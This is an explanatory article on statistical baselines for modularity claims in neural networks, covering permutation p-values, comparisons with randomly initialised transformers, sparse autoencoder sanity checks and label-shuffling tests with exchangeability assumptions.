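# Null models and statistical baselines for testing claims of modularity in network activations

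## Modularity claims and null models

In neural network research, modularity is the idea that a trained network contains parts with separate functions. A module is a set of neurons, attention heads or directions that researchers claim serves one function or topic more than others. A module claimed to handle text on one subject, such as law or chemistry, is a topic-specialised subnetwork. The idea of modularity comes partly from neuroscience, where damage to one brain region can remove one ability and leave the others intact. It also has practical appeal, because engineers could inspect or edit a separable module without disturbing the rest of the network.

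The evidence for a module is usually a statistic, a number computed from the network's activations or weights, such as how many neurons two topics share or how far accuracy falls when researchers switch off a group of neurons. These numbers mean little alone, because two randomly chosen groups of neurons will share some members, and switching off any large group may lower accuracy. A null model lets researchers measure how large the statistic gets when the claimed structure is absent.

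### What researchers measure in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, which passes through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. In each layer, two components take the vector as input and add their output back to it. The attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's vector. The multilayer perceptron (MLP, often called the feed-forward network, or FFN) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to the original length. Each number in the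 longer list is the output of one MLP neuron. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, count 458,752 of these neurons in Mistral-7B, a small open model.

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The word also refers to the vector of these numbers at one layer. The definition of "active" depends on the model. In the translation models of *Neuron Specialization* (2024), the ReLU function sets every negative value to zero, so a neuron is either on or off. Many newer language models use smoother functions with no clean off state, and Armstrong and colleagues instead average the absolute value of the activation over all tokens. The residual stream has no ready-made units, so claims about it usually concern directions, which are weighted combinations of its coordinates, or subspaces spanned by several directions.

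### Four claims with one name

According to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), modularity is widely considered important but hard to define. Part of the difficulty is that people use the word for four different claims.

Perhaps the most familiar modularity claim concerns selectivity, meaning that some units respond more to one topic than to others. Armstrong and colleagues measure a neuron's share for one kind of text by dividing its mean absolute activation on that kind by the sum of its means over all kinds. With four kinds of text, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each, and a neuron that responded to only one kind would have a share of 1 for that kind.

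Another claim, about co-activation, is that units form groups that fire on the same inputs. A researcher can look for these groups in a table of correlations without naming any topic in advance. This claim is easy to confuse with one about weights, that the network connects some groups of units more densely among themselves than with the rest. For either claim, one can draw a graph with neurons as nodes and compute modularity Q, the share of the graph's edge weight that lies within groups minus the share expected under a random graph. The edges are correlations between neurons for the first claim and the network's weights for the second. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q both ways for recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back in as input) and distinguishes the results as functional and structural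 modularity. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) makes the same distinction and focuses on functional modularity, arguing that distinct functions often have to share information, so strict boundaries in the weights could be counterproductive.

The remaining claim is causal, that ablating a group (removing or overwriting its activity) harms one function and spares others. The strict version is a double dissociation, in which ablating group A harms function 1 and spares function 2, while ablating group B does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, regard selectivity as only a proxy for this. Some researchers also test sufficiency, meaning whether the group can carry out the function without the other neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*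 (2026) reports groups of at most 128 neurons that pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer, but on only 10.3% of held-out prompts.

One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. For example, an invented network for text on cooking and law has two inputs and seven ReLU neurons. The first input is 1 on cooking text and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 on law text and 0 otherwise. Neurons 1 to 3 each have a weight of 5 from the cooking input and −5 from the law input, so they output 5 on cooking and 0 on law. Neurons 4 to 6 have these weights swapped. Neuron 7 has a weight of 4 from the cooking input and 6 from the law input, so it outputs 4 on cooking and 6 on law. Later layers use only neuron 7, turning a 4 into a cooking word, a 6 into a law word and a 0 into nonsense.

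Six of the seven neurons are perfectly selective and fire in two separate groups, so the claims about selectivity and co-activation both hold. The weights into those six show no groups if we ignore their signs, because each neuron is connected equally strongly to both inputs. Ablation shows no modularity either. Removing neurons 1 to 3 does not change the output, and removing neuron 7, which is hardly selective, ruins the output for both topics.

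Trained networks show similar mismatches. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a linear classifier (a probe) to the activations and could tell with over 85% accuracy which of four academic subject areas a question came from. Yet of 939,008 neurons in three models, none had a share above 0.60 for any subject. Masking the neurons that leaned most towards a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 0.12 to 0.18 more than a random mask did, and on the other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. They call this effect flat, which is not quite right because accuracy still fell most on the targeted subject, but it is far less specific than the one they found in the same models for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

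Densely connected groups in the weights do not guarantee functional modularity. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* describes simple networks in which the experimenters could set the degree of structural modularity, and only extreme degrees led to functional modularity. A network can also have functional modules that ablating neurons does not reveal. Saha and colleagues found recurrent networks in which ablating subspaces separated two tasks but ablating chosen neurons did not.

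### What a null model preserves and what it destroys

A null model is a procedure that generates data without the claimed structure but with other specified properties of the real data. What a comparison shows depends on which properties the procedure preserves and which it destroys. Drawing new random weights for a network preserves its architecture and the prompts but destroys everything the network learned. Shuffling topic labels among the prompts preserves the trained network and every activation, and destroys only the link between activation and topic. The general recipe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is to keep the architecture, disrupt the mechanism one wants to explain, and rerun the whole method on the result. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

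Null models have a longer history in the study of brain connections. *Null models in network neuroscience* (Váša and Mišić, 2022) describes a spectrum from liberal null models, which control few properties of the real network, to conservative ones, which reproduce many. Beating a liberal null model is easier and proves less. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls a null model a "strawman" if it omits a known feature that the supposed discovery merely restates. A test against a strawman almost always succeeds. The article estimates that more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade had this problem.

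### The p-value and the effect size

Suppose a researcher computes a statistic on the real network, generates B data sets from the null model, and computes the same statistic on each. If b of the B null values reach or exceed the observed one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

The ones are added to include the observed value itself. If the real data came from the null model, that value would be one more draw from the same distribution, so, ignoring ties, it would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 1+B values. The chance of it ranking highest, with b = 0, would be exactly 1/(1+B).

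If no shuffle gives a result as extreme as the observed one, the plain fraction b/B gives a p-value of zero. A true permutation p-value cannot be zero, and the error produces false positives when there are many tests. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about thirty would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. The same procedure applied to every neuron in Mistral-7B would produce about 460 such zeros by chance.

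*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for shuffled data when the null hypothesis permits the shuffling, every shuffle gives a different arrangement, and none reproduces the original. Phipson and Smyth show that the formula slightly overstates the p-value if shuffles can repeat, so the test is conservative in that case.

The smallest possible p-value also depends on the number of null networks drawn. With 20, it is 1/21, or about 0.048, however extraordinary the real network is. With enough data, a difference too small to matter can have a tiny p-value. For these reasons, a p-value cannot stand in for an effect size, which is the distance between the observed value and the null values, expressed as a difference, a ratio or a number of standard deviations. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* distinguishes between using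 a null model to test significance, which it calls statistical inference, and using one to measure effect size, which it calls benchmarking.

### Thirty neurons in common

Suppose a researcher records activations in a layer of 1,000 neurons on algebra prompts and on geometry prompts, lists the 100 most active neurons for each, and finds 30 neurons on both lists. She offers this overlap as evidence of a module for mathematics.

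The simplest null model draws both lists at random, preserving only the size of the layer and the length of the lists. Each neuron on the algebra list then has a 100 in 1,000 chance of being on the geometry list too, so the expected overlap is 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10. The overlap follows a hypergeometric distribution, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The observed overlap of 30 is three times the expected value and seven standard deviations above it. Random lists would overlap by at least 30 about twice in a billion tries. If the researcher simulated 999 pairs of lists, almost certainly none would reach 30, and she would report p = 1/1,000. With 99 pairs, she would report p = 1/100, even though the effect size, 30 against an expected 10, would be the same.

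So far she knows only that the lists are not independent random draws from the layer. Several quite different explanations would produce the same 30.

The least interesting explanation for the overlap is that some neurons are highly active on any text. If 24 of the layer's 1,000 neurons make every list of 100, each list has 76 places left for the other 976 neurons, and chance adds about 6 more in common (76 × 76 / 976), for a total of about 30. A list from an unrelated topic would test this. If algebra and gardening also have 30 neurons in common, the overlap has nothing to do with mathematics. A null model that picks each neuron with a probability matched to its average activity over all text would also test it. Armstrong and colleagues set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons before they look for selective ones, which would remove only one neuron from this layer.

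Real data suggest that random lists of neurons are too weak a baseline for testing modularity. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six large models. These lists overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks within one domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Random lists of the same length would overlap by 0.1% at most. Even the overlap between domains is therefore at least thirty times chance, so a comparison with random lists would make every domain appear connected to every other. The informative comparison is between the overlap within domains and the overlap across them.

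Shared vocabulary could also explain the overlap. Algebra and geometry prompts both contain digits and words like "prove", so neurons that respond to those words will appear on both lists whether or not the network does any mathematics with them. Control prompts that contain the same words but pose no mathematical problem separate the two possibilities. Han and colleagues faced the same objection because their physical tasks mention materials and their social tasks mention feelings. They ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model that fails their reasoning tasks, and found a division between language and everything else but none among the kinds of reasoning. This comparison provides a baseline value without a null distribution, and GPT-2 differs from models of 24 to 123 billion parameters in many ways besides reasoning. They addressed the objection more directly by controlling for similarity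 of meaning between prompts, and found that neuron overlap still carried extra information.

Algebra and geometry prompts resemble each other as inputs, and the architecture alone can turn similar inputs into similar activations, even with random weights. The baseline for this effect is a randomly initialised network with the same architecture. Reports differ on how much the effect matters. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) observed in *Modularity in Transformers* that patterns of neuron importance persist to some extent in randomly initialised models, whereas in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) the similarity between sets of functional neurons was around 0.01 in random models and significantly higher in trained ones.

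The researcher hopes to find learned sharing, meaning that training produced neurons that algebra and geometry both depend on. An overlap that exceeded all the comparisons above would make this likely, but it wouldn't prove that the network depends on the 30 neurons, as the cooking and law network shows. To test that, she would have to ablate them, measure the damage to algebra, geometry and gardening, and compare it with the damage from ablating 30 other neurons of similar activity.

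Shuffling the labels would lead her to the opposite conclusion. If she randomly reassigns the labels "algebra" and "geometry" among the prompts and draws up the lists again, both lists come from the same mixture of prompts. With enough prompts, they will be nearly identical, sharing perhaps 90 neurons. The 30 neurons that the two topics share are therefore more than two random lists would share, but fewer than two random samples of the same text would.

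The method of selecting neurons can affect the overlap between lists as much as the network does. For each language and each academic subject, Armstrong and colleagues listed the 2% of neurons with the highest share, then measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. Random lists would score about 0.010. The language lists scored below 0.003, which they present as near-complete separation. But the subject lists, for which they found no modules, scored 0.0015 or less in five of six pairs. This is probably because a neuron's shares add up to 1, so a high share for one topic leaves less for the others, and ranking by share reduces overlap in any network. A null model can reveal this effect only if it uses the same ranking.

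When a claim survives a null model, the statistic lies well beyond the values that one procedure produced, but the claim may still fail against another null model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes on BERT, an early transformer, predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing at every layer, yet at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A failure also applies only to the null model used. The same test for parts of speech distinguished BERT from the random copies only in the middle layers. This does not show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is already present in the vectors for single tokens and survives a pass through random layers.

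## Comparison with randomly initialised networks

Comparing a trained network with untrained copies tests whether training produced the structure found in it. If a measure of topic specialisation is equally high in both, the trained network may still contain neurons that respond more to legal text than to recipes. But the untrained copies contain such neurons too, so this evidence doesn't show that the network developed them by learning about law. Most people who report a topic-specialised subnetwork mean that the network learned it, so this result is often enough to reject the claim.

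If a trained network scores higher than its randomly initialised copies, the difference could come from anything it learned, because random weights remove all of its learning at once. For example, if training creates neurons that are highly active on any text, the neurons active on algebra and geometry will overlap more in the trained network than in its random copies, even if the network has learned no mathematics.

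### What each kind of randomisation keeps

The simplest way to make a random network for comparison is to draw new weights from the distribution that engineers use to initialise networks before training. A researcher can make as many of these networks as she has time to run.

Some developers also publish the step-0 checkpoint, which holds their model's weights just before training began. Each training run has only one such checkpoint, but unlike a fresh random initialisation, its neurons correspond one-to-one with those of the trained model. Researchers can therefore test whether the neurons that ended up selective already showed some of the same selectivity at step 0.

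Trained weights usually differ in size from starting weights, and a third method corrects for this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the trained matrix. They did this in two versions. One also replaced the embeddings, the vectors with which the tokens enter the network, and the other kept the trained ones. The choice matters because trained embeddings already place related words near each other, and keeping them counts that knowledge as part of the baseline. (Shuffling the trained weights, which is more common in work on neuron graphs, keeps their exact values too.)

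*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists two baselines that are more selective than a fully random network. The first re-initialises a single block, meaning one layer's attention heads and MLP, and leaves the rest of the network trained. Later blocks then receive inputs unlike those in training, so it is safest to compute the statistic at the re-initialised block itself. The second is a partly trained checkpoint, which helps to show when the structure formed. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses checkpoints to follow one hidden dimension through the training of a 24-layer model. At first the dimension responded selectively to the word "work" in only some layers, and later in nearly all of them. This single hand-picked example does not show how many dimensions develop like that.

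| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What a higher score in the trained network shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | Architecture, tokens, prompts | All learning, and the trained size of the weights | Training raised the score, possibly just by changing the size of the weights |
| Step-0 checkpoint | The same, plus the identity of each neuron | The same | Training changed these particular neurons |
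| Re-randomised weights, embeddings replaced | Mean and variance of each weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights | The arrangement matters as well as the size |
| Re-randomised weights, embeddings kept | The same, plus the trained embeddings | What the layers learned | The layers add something that the embeddings lack |
| One block re-initialised | Every other block | What that block learned | Training that block contributed |
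| Partly trained checkpoint | Learning up to that step | Later learning | The score rose after that step |

### Why an untrained transformer can look specialised

An untrained transformer responds differently to different topics because the topics use different words. Even if the embeddings are random, each token gets the same random vector every time it appears. Suppose a token v makes up a share p(v) of all tokens in legal text and q(v) in recipes, and the embeddings have d independent coordinates with variance σ². The expected squared distance between the average embedding of legal text and that of recipes is then

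$$d\,\sigma^2 \sum_v \big(p(v)-q(v)\big)^2,$$

which is zero only if the two kinds of text use every token equally often.

Random layers largely preserve this difference. If a matrix has m rows of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/m, multiplying two vectors by it leaves the squared distance between them unchanged on average, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/m). Each layer of Mistral-7B has 14,336 MLP neurons, so the typical error is about 1.2%. A ReLU shrinks the distances but roughly preserves their order. The residual stream also carries each token's original vector to later layers, since each layer only adds to it. Random attention heads mix in vectors from the preceding text, so even a token like "the" carries some information about the topic.

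The nonlinearity then makes individual neurons respond to some inputs and not others. If two input vectors are θ degrees apart, a ReLU neuron with random weights and no bias has a θ/360 chance of firing only on the first. At 60 degrees, a sixth of the neurons fire only on the first input and another sixth only on the second.

Over a whole topic the preferences are milder, because each neuron's response is averaged over thousands of tokens. Suppose "court" makes up 2% of legal text and never occurs in recipes, and the weighted input to each neuron follows a standard normal distribution across tokens. The average output is then about 0.40. By chance, about 19 of 14,336 neurons will have an input of 3 or more on "court". Such a neuron averages at least 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 3 ≈ 0.45 on legal text, against 0.40 on recipes. This preference is only 13%, but a researcher who ranks neurons by preference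 will pick out these neurons. A second collection of legal text will also contain "court" and rank the same neurons highly. Related topics therefore share neurons even in an untrained network.

### Neuron overlaps in ViT and Mistral 7B

Pochinkov and colleagues compared trained and random versions of two transformers, the image classifier ViT-Base and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. For ViT, the topics were the 20 broad classes of an image collection called CIFAR-100, such as fish or insects. For Mistral, they were parts of a large text collection called the Pile, together with sets of science questions and computer code. They scored each MLP neuron by how much more active it was on the topic than on reference data, which can be written as

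$$S_i = \frac{\text{mean } |a_i| \text{ on the topic}}{\epsilon + \text{mean } |a_i| \text{ on the reference data}},$$

where a_i is the neuron's activation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (Their printed formula has the two averages the other way up, which would rank the least topical neurons first. This is presumably a slip, since removing the neurons chosen for medical papers hurt the model on medical exam questions.)

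The top-ranked neurons were removed until accuracy on the topic fell by a set amount, 20% for Mistral and 50% or 80% for ViT, and the removed neurons became the selection for that topic. On average, a selection contained 12.5% of the neurons in ViT and 3.4% in Mistral.

The removals gave some support for modularity in the trained models. In ViT, damage to one class spread mostly to similar classes, for example among fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles, although much of this selectivity disappeared at the 80% target. Mistral's results were more mixed. Removing the neurons for legal opinions had only a modest effect on professional law questions, and removing those for philosophy papers harmed performance on European Parliament text more than removing the neurons for that text did. The study has no matching removal test on randomly initialised networks, because their accuracy is already no better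 than chance.

For every pair of topics, the researchers measured what share of one topic's neurons also appeared on the other's list. The overall pattern was similar in the trained and random models, but training shrank the most extreme overlaps, especially between topics that seem unrelated. It also greatly increased the overlap between some related classes that had little in the random model, such as the two classes of vehicles. In Mistral, overlaps generally fell, but those between related collections, such as two sets of medical papers, stayed the same or rose.

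Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that some structure is present from the start and that training refines it. They take this as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin originally proposed that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork whose starting weights let it match the accuracy of the full network when trained alone.

A simpler explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that the pattern comes from the inputs, as in the example of "court". The random Mistral was one arbitrary draw of weights, not the network from which Mistral's developers started training, so neuron 500 in the trained model did not develop from neuron 500 in the random one. The two models share an architecture and the texts that the researchers ran through them, so a pattern common to both most likely comes from these. Testing the lottery ticket reading would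 require the step-0 checkpoint, to see whether the same neurons were selective before and after training. A second random draw would also help, because if the inputs are responsible, it should show the same pattern of overlaps between topics but in different neurons.

Another measurement in this study gives better evidence of learned structure. The researchers used MoEfication to sort each layer's neurons into equal-sized clusters with similar input weights, 96 clusters in ViT and 128 in Mistral. They then measured whether a topic's neurons gathered in a few clusters, on a scale from 0.5 (perfectly even) to 1 (all in one cluster). The neurons gathered more in the trained models than in the random ones, most strongly in the early layers of ViT and in the early and late layers of Mistral.

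The random model is a much better baseline here than the bottom of the scale. A ViT-Base layer has 3,072 MLP neurons, so each of the 96 clusters has 32, and a list of 12.5% of the layer's neurons includes an average of four from each cluster. Chance alone makes those counts uneven enough to score about 0.63. The excess over the random model suggests that training gives neurons with similar input weights similar topic preferences, which word frequencies alone would not predict. But the comparison uses only one random seed for each architecture, and the researchers call their interpretation "somewhat qualitative".

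### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Claims about directions in the residual stream often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. The strength of each direction on a given token is called a latent. If a latent is active mainly on financial text, for example, researchers may call it a finance feature. To label thousands of latents, they ask a language model to write an explanation of each, then measure how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active.

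Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with published step-0 checkpoints, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained model, the step-0 model and both re-randomised versions. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding with a fresh noise vector at every occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent vector. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had Llama-3.1-70B explain them. In the main test, they gave Llama text with certain tokens marked and had it judge from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places.

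In Pythia-6.9b, the trained and random networks had overlapping scores when given consistent tokens, while the noise control, which used trained weights with inconsistent tokens, scored near chance. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the input has a stable vocabulary. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers clearly separated trained from random networks.

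The latents in the trained and random models were quite different. In the step-0 model, one latent in layer 12 fired on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. It was easy to explain because it fired on one word, whatever the topic. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. To measure the difference, the researchers computed the entropy of each latent's activation over token types, which is zero if the latent responds to a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more. Entropy rose with depth in the trained model and stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain.

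Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores. The first is that language already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. If an input is x = Dz + noise, where z lists a few active features and D turns them into a vector, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, which is still a sum of a few active features plus noise, but with different feature directions. The second is that random networks add sparsity themselves. In toy experiments, the outputs of a random MLP did look sparser than its inputs. They leave open which effect dominates. The data probably matters too, because in a study they cite, autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight fork, doesn't correspond to a single token as "trainers" does.

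A baseline can also randomise part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders with one half frozen at random values. In concept detection with five latents at a time, they scored within 3–8% of fully trained autoencoders. A high score therefore may not require the network or the autoencoder to have learned much.

Other statistics separate trained and random models better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of three models, using a score where 0.5 is chance. The trained models averaged 0.801 (Qwen 3.5-4B), 0.763 (Gemma 3-4B) and 0.844 (Mistral 7B), while their random versions averaged 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679. The random models' margins above chance were therefore 36% to 52% of the trained models' margins. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarity between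 input embeddings that passes through the random layers. Only Mistral's random version had features above the 0.75 cut-off (11 of 175). Each trained model was compared with only one random version, so the results don't show how much the effect size varies between random initialisations.

### Probes on a hundred random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with a deliberately bad analysis. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, as expected when testing many directions, and correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them. However, a probe trained on the same activations also beat chance on held-out sentences. Words such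 as "awful" affect the average vector even when the weights are random, so the probe's accuracy may reflect real information about the input.

No layer of BERT passed the formal test on film reviews against 100 randomly initialised copies, but BERT's margin over the copies still grew in later layers. The test used only 1,000 sentences, so it might have missed a modest amount of learning.

A further experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the blocks above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38% after the random blocks. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

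The slight improvement amounts to 25 standard deviations because the 100 random networks hardly differed from one another. This is a good reason to report the difference in the original units as well. The conclusion also depends on the null model. This one kept the embeddings, so the test shows that the blocks add a little geographical information. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, most of that 45% would probably have counted as learned.

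### Face and number units in untrained vision networks

*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) reported face-selective units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, when its weights were randomly permuted. A fuller study, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021), tested 100 random AlexNets and found an average of 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in the last convolutional layer. About 43 units would pass its threshold of p < 0.001, uncorrected for multiple tests, by chance, so chance explains only a small part of the 250. The units also preferred faces in four sets of new images, and they responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects. The random networks also contained units selective for non-face objects.

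The evidence for number-selective units was weaker. One study reported units in a trained network that were tuned to particular numbers of dots, but it used only seven images for each combination of number and image type. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) repeated the analysis with up to 100 images. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2% at 20 images and eventually to zero. With few enough images, the analysis also identified number-selective units in a random network.

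Later work suggests that small samples are not the whole explanation. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also reports number-selective units in an untrained network, though they responded more variably than those in the trained network and mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers. A simple mechanism can produce such units. Many random units become steadily more or less active as dots are added, and *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites work showing that a weighted sum of these increasing and decreasing responses can produce a preference for a particular number.

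In a recent reply, *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) dispute the findings on faces. They tested 20 untrained networks, with five random initialisations of each of four architectures. They counted a unit as selective only if it responded more to its preferred category than to each of the others, with a t-value above 7 in every comparison. By this standard, none of the untrained networks had selective units for faces, bodies and scenes, while trained networks reliably did. At a threshold of 3, untrained networks did have selective units, but those units' preferences did not consistently carry over to new images.

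They conclude that training is essential for category selectivity. Their disagreement with Baek and colleagues is probably largely about degree, because a unit can prefer faces too weakly to pass t > 7 and still pass p < 0.001. Counting the units above one threshold hides these differences in strength. For a claim about topic neurons in a language model, comparing the whole distribution of selectivity in trained and random networks would be more informative, with selectivity measured on prompts not used to choose the neurons.

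### How many random networks a test needs

The smallest possible p-value with K random networks is 1/(K+1), so one network can give 0.5 at best, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19. A researcher who tests each of 32 layers separately and divides the 0.05 threshold by 32 to correct for multiple comparisons needs at least 639 random networks.

Testing one random network on more prompts makes its score more precise, but does not show how much the score would change with another draw of weights. Treating its thousands of neurons as independent evidence has the same problem. By this standard, the random comparisons in Pochinkov and colleagues and *The Signs Were Always There* cannot support a significance test. Heap and colleagues used five random seeds for their smallest model, which is enough for a rough estimate of the spread across random networks.

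A researcher who assumes that the scores of random networks follow a normal distribution can use fewer networks. With five random networks, a trained network reaches p < 0.05 in a one-sided test if its score is at least 2.3 standard deviations above their mean, with the standard deviation estimated from those five. With two, its score must be at least 7.7 standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation cannot be estimated from only one.

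Neuron statistics and probes can usually be compared across many random networks, because each additional network requires only a forward pass over the prompts and perhaps a new probe. Sparse autoencoders take more compute, since each random network needs its own. Comparing one trained network with even a hundred random ones supports a conclusion about that trained network only. A general claim that training produces topic modules would also require several independently trained networks.

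### Differences in scale and shape

An objection to all these comparisons is that trained and untrained activations differ in ways unrelated to modules. Their typical size may differ, and trained transformers often have a few residual-stream dimensions with extremely large values. A count of neurons above a fixed activation threshold would change with these differences in size even if the topics made no difference.

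Some statistics avoid the problem of size because they don't depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation leaves correlations unchanged and affects the ratio score of Pochinkov and colleagues only through the tiny constant ε. Baek and colleagues also varied the spread of their random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value and found about as many face units throughout. This result offers limited reassurance, because in a network of ReLU units without bias terms, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant only multiplies its outputs by that constant, so every unit's relative preferences stay the same.

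Transformers are more sensitive to the size of their weights. In a small transformer with 512 coordinates in the residual stream, normalised inputs, and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 (a common default), an attention head's scores before the softmax have a standard deviation of about 0.2. A token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets only about 1.2 times the attention weight of an average token, so the head mixes the preceding text almost evenly. Larger random weights would make the head much more selective without any learning.

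Heap and colleagues re-randomised the weights of trained networks while preserving their mean and variance. On several measures, the resulting networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 model did, especially in larger models. This suggests that comparison with a freshly initialised network can exaggerate the effect of training. The re-randomised networks are therefore the stricter baseline. They do not preserve relationships between weights, such as the few directions along which a trained matrix may stretch its input most, so their activations can still be distributed differently from those of the trained network.

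A baseline can be matched more closely to a specific alternative explanation. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) examines MLP neurons whose inputs divide into known parts. Such a neuron might look specialised merely because most of its weight falls on one part. To test this, the researchers preserved the length of each neuron's weight vector on the routing and predictive parts of its input, but randomised the direction within each part. At their main threshold, at most about one in four million active neurons then counted as specialised, far fewer than in the trained networks.

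For neurons in a language model, a researcher can also replace each neuron's activations with their ranks across prompts, in both trained and random networks, before computing anything else. This removes differences between neurons in how large their activations are and how they are distributed. But it also discards information she may want, because a neuron that fires very strongly on chemistry then looks the same as one that prefers it only slightly but just as consistently.

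## Shuffled prompt labels and permutation tests

Shuffling the topic labels avoids these differences in scale, because it leaves the trained network and every activation unchanged. The researcher reassigns the labels among the prompts at random and checks whether the true labels fit the activations better than the random ones do. This is a permutation test. For a claim about topic neurons, it works as follows:

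1. Record the activations on every prompt.
2. Run the whole analysis with the true labels, including any selection of neurons, and note the statistic.
3. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, keeping the number of prompts per topic the same.
4. Run the whole analysis again with the shuffled labels and note the new value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compute the p-value from the rank of the true value among all the values.

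The network processes each prompt only once, so a thousand shuffles usually cost far less than a thousand random networks.

The average over the shuffles is also a baseline for effect size. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) measures how accurately linguistic features predict a label and compares the result with the average of 10,000 shuffles instead of zero.

### The null hypothesis and exchangeability

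The null hypothesis is that the labels carry no information about the activations. More exactly, if n prompts include n₁ on the first topic, n₂ on the second and so on up to n_k, then every way of assigning the labels has the same probability given the activations:

$$\Pr(\text{labels} \mid \text{activations}) = \frac{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_k!}{n!}.$$

The true value is then equally likely to hold any rank, as the p-value formula requires.

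In a medical trial, this would be true by design, because experimenters assign treatments at random. Nobody assigns topics to texts at random, so the test depends on an assumption called exchangeability. Prompts are exchangeable if reordering them leaves the joint distribution of their activations unchanged. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, point out that this is weaker than independence, since exchangeable observations can depend on each other as long as they all do so equally. For example, fifty prompts that open with the same instruction will have similar activations, but this alone doesn't make any two of them more alike than any other two. If ten of the fifty come from one textbook, those ten probably resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, and the assumption fails.

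### Tokens, prompts and documents

In each layer, 100 prompts of 500 tokens give 50,000 token vectors. Vectors from different texts are not exchangeable, because tokens from one text share a subject and a vocabulary, and the attention heads mix the preceding text into each of them. Shuffling labels among tokens ignores this resemblance and creates labellings that could never occur, such as one that labels half of a recipe's tokens as law. The unit to shuffle is the prompt, or the source document if several prompts come from the same one. If documents supply different numbers of prompts, the researcher can average each document's activations first.

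*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the general error of treating dependent observations as independent. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Brain scans closely parallel tokens. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that successive scans of one person are correlated, so a group study has to treat people, rather than scans, as exchangeable.

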